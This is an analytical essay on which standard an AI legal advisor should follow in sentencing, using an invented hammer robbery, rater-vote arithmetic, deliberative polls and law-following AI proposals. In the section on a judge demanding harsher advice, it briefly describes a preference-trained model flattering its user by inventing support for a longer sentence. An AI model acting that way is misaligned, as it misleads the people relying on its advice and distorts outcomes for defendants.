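Sometimes an advisor must consider community standards to follow the law, because the law refers to them. The jury is the oldest example. In some American states, including Texas, jurors may choose the sentence. In *A Criminal Law We Can Call Our Own?*, the philosopher Duff (2017) sees citizens' active roles in the criminal process as part of what would make the law theirs. This is a different route to Kleinfeld's ideal, since people can help apply a law even if its content does not match their initial opinions.

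The late legal scholar William Stuntz wanted to give juries more to decide. According to Law & Liberty's *Stuntz's Criminal Law*, he called vaguely defined crimes "democracy's friend", because jurors would have to judge whether the defendant's conduct was really wrong. Robinson and Wilt think broad offences are one of the problems. The disagreement is partly about who uses the discretion these laws create. Most American convictions follow a guilty plea, so at present a vague law mainly gives power to prosecutors. Stuntz hoped vague laws would lead to more trials.

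Negligence law requires people to take as much care as a *reasonable person* would in their position. American juries usually apply this standard, while in England a judge normally does. The standard refers to the community but does not simply adopt the average person's habits. In a famous American case from 1932, a court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs had none, but the court said that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A survey of what people do would have misled an AI advisor in that case, although a survey of what they think others ought to do might not have.

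American constitutional law refers more explicitly to the community's moral views. The Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and in 1958 the Supreme Court said that its meaning comes from "evolving standards of decency". To find those standards, the Court has looked mainly at what legislatures enact and what juries decide. It has relied much less on opinion polls, and some justices have objected strongly to using them at all. In 2005, when the Court banned the death penalty for crimes committed under the age of 18, it noted that 30 states already prohibited the practice, including 12 with no death penalty at all. The justices also applied their own judgment of whether the punishment was proportionate.

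These doctrines generally use community standards to limit punishment. Courts can strike down a penalty under the Eighth Amendment for being too harsh, but not for being too lenient. American juries must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime, so a single juror can prevent a conviction. Cover (2019) argues in *Supermajoritarian Criminal Justice* that punishment should have the support of much more than a bare majority, and that the American system has lost the structures that once ensured this. On this view, a survey in which 55% of people want six years for the hammer robber would be a poor reason to exceed the guideline's four. But if 90% thought four years too harsh, the judge would have a better reason to look for a lawful way to go lower.

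### Deliberative polls and sentencing councils

Two existing institutions combine public judgment with expertise. In a *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin invented, researchers poll a random sample of a few hundred people, bring them together to question experts and discuss the subject, and then poll them again. Pettit recommends the method for showing governments what informed opinion would be. He suggests it for disputes such as where to build roads and prisons, but prefers a standing commission for sentencing.

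The first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994, brought together about 300 people from across Britain for a weekend to discuss crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. That is a large shift for one weekend, and larger than the change in Tasmanian jurors' general views after they read a booklet of facts. A follow-up ten months later found that a good part of the change in participants' views had lasted. But the participants considered general policy and did not sentence anyone, so an advisor could not learn from the poll what sentence the hammer robber should get. They also had no power, and nobody had to respond to their views.

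A *sentencing council* has more power but usually less contact with the public. Minnesota created one of the first, a commission that includes judges, lawyers, police and ordinary citizens. Its guidelines took effect in 1980 and took the state's prison capacity into account. Minnesota has had one of the lowest imprisonment rates in America since then, but the guidelines don't fully explain this because the rate was already low before the commission existed. The guidelines also weren't fully protected from political pressure. In 1989, after several notorious killings, the legislature told the commission to make public safety its main concern and lengthened many sentences for violence.

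The Sentencing Council for England and Wales had a similar experience more recently. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, explains in *David Lammy should reverse the proposed "democratic lock" over the Sentencing Council* (2025) that a revised guideline encouraged judges to ask for a background report before sentencing certain offenders, including people with drug problems, victims of domestic abuse and members of ethnic or religious minorities. The justice secretary and her opponent both called this "two-tier justice", and the government passed emergency legislation to block that part of the guideline. It then proposed the rule, now in force, that a minister must approve every new guideline.

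Gill argues that the veto makes ministers personally responsible for each change, and so exposes the guidelines to the competition to appear tough that the Council was meant to prevent. A supporter of the veto could answer that treating offenders differently by ethnicity or religion, even in deciding who gets a report, is the kind of question that elected politicians should settle. Gill replies that Parliament can overrule the Council on a single issue, as it had just done, without taking control of everything else. He also doubts that the veto is more democratic, because people asked about specific offences tend to choose sentences similar to the courts' or milder. That overstates the evidence, because YouGov's respondents chose much longer terms for burglary and robbery.

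Average prison sentences rose after 2009 and kept rising through most of the Council's first decade. Parliament raised some penalties and the mix of cases changed, so the Council may have had little to do with the increase. But the figures don't support the fear that expert bodies will impose lenient sentences on an unwilling public.

The two institutions could be combined. Before revising the robbery guideline, the Council could give several hundred randomly chosen people full case files, let them question judges, victims and probation officers, and record their rankings and sentences. It could then publish the results and explain any departures from them, much as Robinson and Wilt would require legislatures to do. An AI advisor could apply the resulting guideline like any other. The public would have influenced the standard before the robber's case began, and both the robber and the judge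 would know what it was.

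## The possible alignment targets compared on one case

Until a sentencing council works in that way, developers of AI legal advisors have to choose among existing standards. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel described several meanings of "aligned". A model might do what a person literally tells it to do, what the person meant, what their past choices suggest they want, what they would want if well informed, what is good for them, or what is morally right. Gabriel argued that technical research alone cannot settle the choice, and that developers should look for principles that people could accept as fair despite disagreeing about morality.

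An AI legal advisor has five realistic alignment targets. It could follow majority preference, which is what most people choose when asked quickly, or informed public judgment, which is what they choose after reading the case file. It could follow current law, meaning the statutes, guidelines and precedents in force, or the wishes of the institution that instructs it, such as a court, a prosecutor's office or a platform. It could also state the law and report public views separately, without combining them into one number.

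### One robbery, five answers

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example places the hammer robbery in an invented country whose guideline gives a range of three to five years and a starting point of four. Nine people read a one-line description of the crime, and each chooses a sentence. A week later, the same nine choose again after reading the whole file, which covers the £300, the assistant's bad nights, and the robber's clean record and remorse.

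| | Quick answers | Answers after the full file |
|---|---|---|
| Years chosen | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15, 20 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 |
| Median | 6 | 4 |
| Mean | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Answers inside the guideline range | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

No sentence has a majority among the quick answers, so "majority preference" needs a voting rule. If people compare two terms at a time and vote for the one closer to their own answer, six years beats every alternative. If the developer instead takes the most common answer, the result is four years, which two people chose. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the public's preference is above the guideline range or at the starting point. The table below uses six years, the head-to-head winner.

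| Target | What the advisor recommends |
|---|---|
| Majority preference | 6 years |
| Informed public judgment | 4 years |
| Current law | 3 to 5 years, starting from 4 and moving down for the clean record and the remorse |
| The instructing institution's wishes | 3 years if a court with full prisons wants the shortest lawful term, 5 if a prosecutor's office wants the longest |
| Law and public views reported separately | "The guideline gives 3 to 5 years, starting from 4. Nine people who read the file chose between 2 and 8, with a median of 4." |

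Informed public judgment matches the law's starting point here only because the example was written that way. Real people who read a full case file can still be harsher than judges, as the Dutch readers were. Matching figures would also diverge if the legislature raised the range to six to eight years, because that would immediately change the law's starting point but not the nine readers' judgment.

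Kolt and colleagues' view that law sets a minimum needs adjusting here, because a sentencing range also sets a maximum. The two limits in this case are two years apart, so an advisor could use informed public judgment to choose a sentence between them without contradicting the guideline. But the guideline already includes instructions for choosing that sentence by weighing the facts of the case, and the advisor would have to follow them wherever public opinion conflicted with them.

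### How quick answers become a model's standard

Developers usually train a model through preference learning rather than giving it an answer such as "six years" directly. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* explains that developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to build a second model, the *reward model*, which scores every answer. They then train the original model to produce answers that score highly. The method is attractive because raters only have to recognise a "helpful" or "just" answer, so nobody has to define those terms.

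The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B has the score r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. When the scores are equal, the chance is one half. Turning the formula round gives the difference that fits a set of votes:

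r(A) − r(B) = ln(votes for A / votes for B)

If the nine people choose between an answer recommending four years and one recommending six, and they go by their quick views, five prefer six (those who said 6, 8, 10, 15 and 20) and three prefer four. The person who said five is equally far from both, so counts as half a vote for each. Six years wins by 5.5 votes to 3.5, so its score is higher by ln(5.5/3.5), or about 0.45, and the formula gives a 61% chance that a rater prefers it.

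After the same people have read the file, five prefer four years, two prefer six and two are undecided. Four years now wins by 6 votes to 3. The score for six years is ln(2), or about 0.69, lower than the score for four, and the chance that a rater prefers six falls to 33%. The developer used the same formula in both cases and changed only what the raters had read before choosing.

The last step of training can turn a narrow preference into a nearly fixed rule. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the strength of that penalty is a number, β. If the model was at first equally likely to recommend four years or six, training that works perfectly leaves it with these odds:

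odds of six rather than four = exp((r(6) − r(4)) / β)

With β at 1, training on the quick votes produces a model that recommends six years 61% of the time, matching the raters' split. If β is lowered to 0.1, which weakens the penalty, the odds rise to about 92 to 1 and the model recommends six years 99% of the time. Real training uses thousands of comparisons and never works perfectly, but it shifts the model in the same direction. A judge who consulted this advisor would see a confident "six years" and no sign that the raters had split 5.5 to 3.5, or that they would have preferred four years if they had read the file.

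### What is lost when raters disagree

The formula gives each answer a single score, so it cannot distinguish doubt from disagreement. A 61% preference for a six-year sentence over a four-year one might mean that every rater was slightly unsure, or that 61% were certain of six years and 39% were certain of four. A judge would want to know which, because most people would probably accept either sentence if raters were unsure, but either would probably anger many people if raters were certain and divided.

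The data also don't record how strongly people feel, because the rater who wanted twenty years counts no more than the one who wanted six. If the developer shows the raters only terms of four and six years, the data won't show that one of them wanted twenty, or that another wanted two after reading the file.

The most serious loss is the disagreement between groups. If 60 raters from quiet suburbs prefer six years, and 40 from the district where both the robber and the assistant live prefer four, the pooled model recommends six everywhere. The people who know most about such robberies then have no influence on the result. Caputo warns that powerful AI systems may crush minority views that their training leaves out, and cites Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues' phrase "the tyranny of the crowdworker" to describe the power paid raters hold over everybody else.

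One partial remedy is to keep and report the whole spread of answers. Another is Caputo's proposal to combine general principles with decided cases. People would first choose principles, such as "a clean record should shorten a sentence". A model would then generate cases that test them, and people would decide those cases. When people who began from different principles reach the same result, they have what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Two readers of the robbery file might agree on four years without settling what prison is for, one because the man deserves it and the other because a longer term would make him harder to reform.

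The proposal suits sentencing because lawyers already use cases to work out what rules mean. It would not reconcile the reader who wants two years with the one who wants eight, since they disagree about the case itself. Caputo also says that only experiments can show whether such a system would improve on current training.

### Judging the man, the machine or its designers

Even a careful survey of informed people has to specify whom they are judging. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether that choice affects people's judgments. Their 1,002 American participants read a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway mine train is about to kill the four miners on board. Diverting it onto a side track would save them but kill another miner. Chen and Xie randomly assigned each participant to judge a repairman at the switch, a repair robot, a repair robot described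 as programmed by the company's engineers, or those engineers.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants held the repairman and the robot to much the same standard. When the story mentioned the engineers, approval of the robot sacrificing one person to save four fell by 9 percentage points on the first question and 10 on the second, and neither drop is likely to be due to chance. The evidence for a difference from the repairman is weaker, since neither the programmed robot nor the engineers differed significantly from him on whether the train should be diverted.

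Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Programming may turn a tragic exception into a standing rule for every future accident, or people may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. A language model sorted the participants' written reasons by theme. Of those judging the programmed robot, 12% objected to machines deciding, compared with 8% of those judging the robot whose engineers were not mentioned. Familiarity with AI made no detectable difference to the answers.

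Most participants approved of diverting the train in every version, so a model that followed the majority would have acted the same way each time. Nobody in the study chose a punishment, though. Prison terms lie on a scale, so a small shift in answers can change the result. If the one person in nine who gave six years as a quick answer had said five, the median would have been five, which is inside the guideline range.

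A developer could ask the public at least three questions about the hammer robber. What sentence should the judge give him? What sentence should an AI recommend to the judge? What sentence should a company program its AI to recommend for every robber like him? Nobody has tested whether the answers differ. The first question fits an advisor best, since the judge still passes the sentence. But the third more accurately describes what the developer is doing, because the advisor will apply the same standard in every court that uses it.

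Participants' answers also depended on whether they were asked what was permissible or what should be done. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 thought it impermissible to divert the train but said that it should be diverted anyway. Similarly, asking people whether a six-year sentence would be acceptable may get a different answer from asking whether the judge should impose it.

### The case for following the law, and what it leaves open

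*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. It uses "agents" to mean systems that can do anything on a computer as competently as a human expert. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, traces the idea to the law of agency, under which people who act for somebody else must still obey the law and answer for their own violations.

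The proposal concerns an AI's own actions, but the reasons for preferring law to other standards also apply to advice. The main alternative O'Keefe and colleagues consider is for developers to choose ethical limits themselves. They recall the anger in 2024 when Google's image generator, tuned to show a range of people, drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943. They argue that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values.

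O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add some practical advantages of using law as the target. Lawyers broadly agree on which documents count as law, legal prohibitions are usually more exact than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about what those prohibitions mean. No court can settle the disagreement when nine readers are split between two years and eight.

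One objection is that the law addresses persons, and an AI is not a person. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, accepts that telling an AI to follow the law is currently rather like telling a cow to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues would solve this by imposing legal duties on AI agents. An AI legal advisor hardly needs that solution, because the judge already has a duty to follow the guideline and the advisor only has to describe that duty correctly.

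A more direct objection to "current law" as a target is that its meaning depends on the method of interpretation, which somebody has to choose. Suppose a guideline raises the sentence if the robber "produces" a weapon, and the robber has a hammer hanging from his belt in plain view but never touches it. A *textualist*, who goes by the ordinary meaning of the words, would probably conclude that he did not produce it. A *purposivist*, who asks what the rule is for, might conclude that he did, since the assistant saw the hammer and was afraid. Judges disagree about which method to use, so an advisor that adopts either one without saying so is taking a side in that dispute.

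Laws may also work badly if everybody applies them every time. Suppose that a statute allows judges to add a year for any robbery committed at night, and that they do so in 30 of every 100 such cases, adding an average of 0.3 years per case. If an advisor points out the rule in every case and judges always follow the advice, the average rises to a full year, although the legislature hasn't changed the law. The workshop proceedings discuss the same danger in privacy law, where automatic monitoring could enforce rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. One reply is that uneven enforcement is also unfair, since the 30 robbers who got the extra year had done the same thing as the other 70. An advisor could tell judges how often the power is used and let them decide whether the pattern makes sense.

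Scale also makes mistakes more serious. When one judge misreads a guideline, the error affects that judge's cases until an appeal court corrects it, but an advisor's error can reach every court on the same day. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly worry that a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following AI, and suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI may also come to shape the law that is supposed to guide it. If judges follow an advisor and developers train the next version on the resulting sentences, the new version learns partly from the old one's advice.

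### Unjust laws

The five targets lead to different recommendations when the law is bad. Suppose the invented country passes a minimum sentence of twelve years for any robbery with a tool. Only two of the nine quick answers are that high, and nobody who had read the file chose more than eight years. A model aimed at majority preference would still recommend six years, and one aimed at informed judgment would recommend four, but the judge could not lawfully impose either. A model aimed at current law would recommend twelve. A model that follows its institution would do whatever the institution asked, which offers no protection against a bad law if the government that passed it also runs the advisor.

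An advisor that reports the law and public views separately does better here. It would tell the judge that the minimum is twelve years, that no reader of the file wanted more than eight, and that there may be a lawful way to avoid the minimum, such as a narrower reading of "tool".

Kolt and colleagues hold that a robustly aligned AI would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find lesser injustices harder, because a model that picks which laws to follow would weaken the principle that the law applies equally to everyone. They mention international human rights as one possible guide. On this view, an advisor could refuse to calculate a sentence under a statute that punishes one race more than another, yet still calculate the twelve years and describe the objections to them. Public opinion would be a poor safeguard against the discriminatory statute,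 since a majority may well support a law against a minority it dislikes.

### Gaps in the law

Sometimes the law has no answer. Suppose the robber flies a small drone at the assistant's face instead of using a hammer. The guideline has categories for guns, knives and blunt objects, but not for drones.

Caputo compares a judge's precedents with a model's training data because both supply past patterns that the judge or model has to extend to new cases. The comparison also shows a limit of reasoning from precedent. Some principle has to determine which resemblances between cases count, and the earlier cases may not contain one. For example, a drone resembles a thrown stone if what matters is the injury it can do, but it is closer to a gun if what matters is that the victim cannot get away.

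O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for an AI to deal with unclear law. It could rely on its own legal reasoning, which might lead it to radical conclusions that no court would share. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which ties its answer to a body with authority. They would limit what the prediction may take into account. Knowing that a particular judge accepts bribes might improve a forecast, but it has no bearing on what the law is. Predicting a trial judge's own decision would give that judge no guidance, so an AI advising the judge would do better to predict which sentences an appeal court would uphold.

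Public judgment is most useful here. A panel could rank the drone against a fist, a hammer and a gun, and the law would still set the amount. The institution could also fill the gap with an instruction if it has the authority. A sentencing council could issue a note on drones, but the company that sells the software could not. An advisor that reports law and opinion separately would tell the judge that no rule covers the case, and give the competing readings and the panel's ranking.

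The guideline's drafters deliberately set a range two years wide so that judges could use their discretion to respond to the facts. An advisor that used a poll to pick a fixed number within that range would take that discretion away.

### Several jurisdictions

A robbery seldom raises the question of which country's law applies, because a criminal court normally applies its own country's law. But a model trained largely on another country's cases may base its advice on that country's sentences without anybody noticing. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues list dependence on jurisdiction as a basic limit of tests of legal AI, so a high score on American law would not show that a model can advise an English judge.

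Contracts and online posts cross borders more often. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law an AI might follow, including where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where the people it affects live. They note that it is also unclear whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. The parties to a contract have often chosen a law themselves. If someone in Texas writes a post that someone in Berlin reads, both American and German law may matter.

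If the advisor follows public opinion, the developer still has to decide which public. Americans and French people differed so much over the same hateful post that a pooled figure would describe neither group. A platform that follows only its own policy can give one answer worldwide, but that answer may be illegal in some places where people read the post. The advisor should therefore name the jurisdiction it has assumed, so that a user can correct the assumption if it is wrong.

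### A user who asks for harsher advice

The judge in the robbery case is angry and types, "Three to five years is an insult. Give me a reason for seven." A model trained to please its users may supply one. Caputo reports that preference learning can produce such flattery, and in a courtroom it would make the judge's anger seem independently supported.

One judge's demand doesn't change the law or public opinion. An advisor that follows current law could explain what would justify a sentence above the range, such as a serious injury, and point out that nothing in the file does. If the advisor follows the institution's wishes, its answer depends on whose wishes count. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the court that built the tool would outrank the judge using it.

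Some requests for harsher advice are legitimate. A prosecutor may ask for the best argument for five years, and loyalty within the law allows the model to supply it. The model could stress the assistant's bad nights and the planning that carrying a hammer suggests, but it should not invent an earlier conviction or misstate the sentencing range. An advisor that reports the law separately can help with the argument without changing the range it states. A developer can easily test this by submitting the same file with a calm request and an angry one and checking that the stated range is identical.

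### A judge, a disputant and a moderator

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI should not be aligned to anybody's preferences, but to standards appropriate to its social role, which the people with a stake in that role should be able to agree on. Kolt and colleagues note that the law also assigns duties by role, with different ones for company directors, government officials and lawyers. In the hammer robbery case, an advisor can have any of three roles, and each favours a different target.

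For the judge, the best target is current law, with the steps of the calculation shown. Reporting public views separately has clear advantages when a law is unjust or has a gap, but in a routine case, a judge who reads "guideline 4, public 6" may unintentionally drift towards five, particularly in American states that elect judges. Reporting only the answers of people who have read the file would reduce this risk, as would asking the judge to record a provisional sentence first. A court could also decide that public views should inform the writing of guidelines but not individual cases. That would be more cautious, since nobody has tested how judges react to such figures.

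Suppose the shop assistant wants compensation from the robber for the wages she lost. A court would probably award her £3,000, but he is in prison and has almost no money. His family offers £1,500 at once and a letter of apology. Kolt and colleagues describe proposals to give AI systems a *fiduciary* duty to act strictly in the user's interests while avoiding wrongdoing. This target suits her advisor, which should work for her, though it would be wrong for a judge's advisor. Her advisor would tell her what a court would probably award her and how likely she is to collect it, then ask what matters to her. If she wants a harsher letter to the family, the advisor can write one, as long as it contains no false claims or unlawful threats.

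A friend of the robber posts the assistant's photograph with a drawing of a hammer over her face. The platform's policy, also invented, is to remove a first threat and suspend the poster for seven days. The moderator's advisor should start from that policy. Following majority preference instead would be dangerous, because the assistant's protection might then depend on how much the public liked her. Americans were far more willing to remove a threat against LGBTQ people than the same threat against a Christian driver.

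The advisor should also check that the policy complies with the law of the relevant countries, which may treat the post as witness intimidation, and that its penalties are proportionate. Informed public judgment is useful when the policy is unclear, for instance if the hammer might be a joke about the shop's tool department. The company can also use it to find rules that need improvement. If a panel that had seen the whole exchange wanted a month's suspension, but the policy offered nothing between a one-week suspension and a permanent ban, the advisor could apply the one-week suspension and report the panel's view to the people who write the policy.
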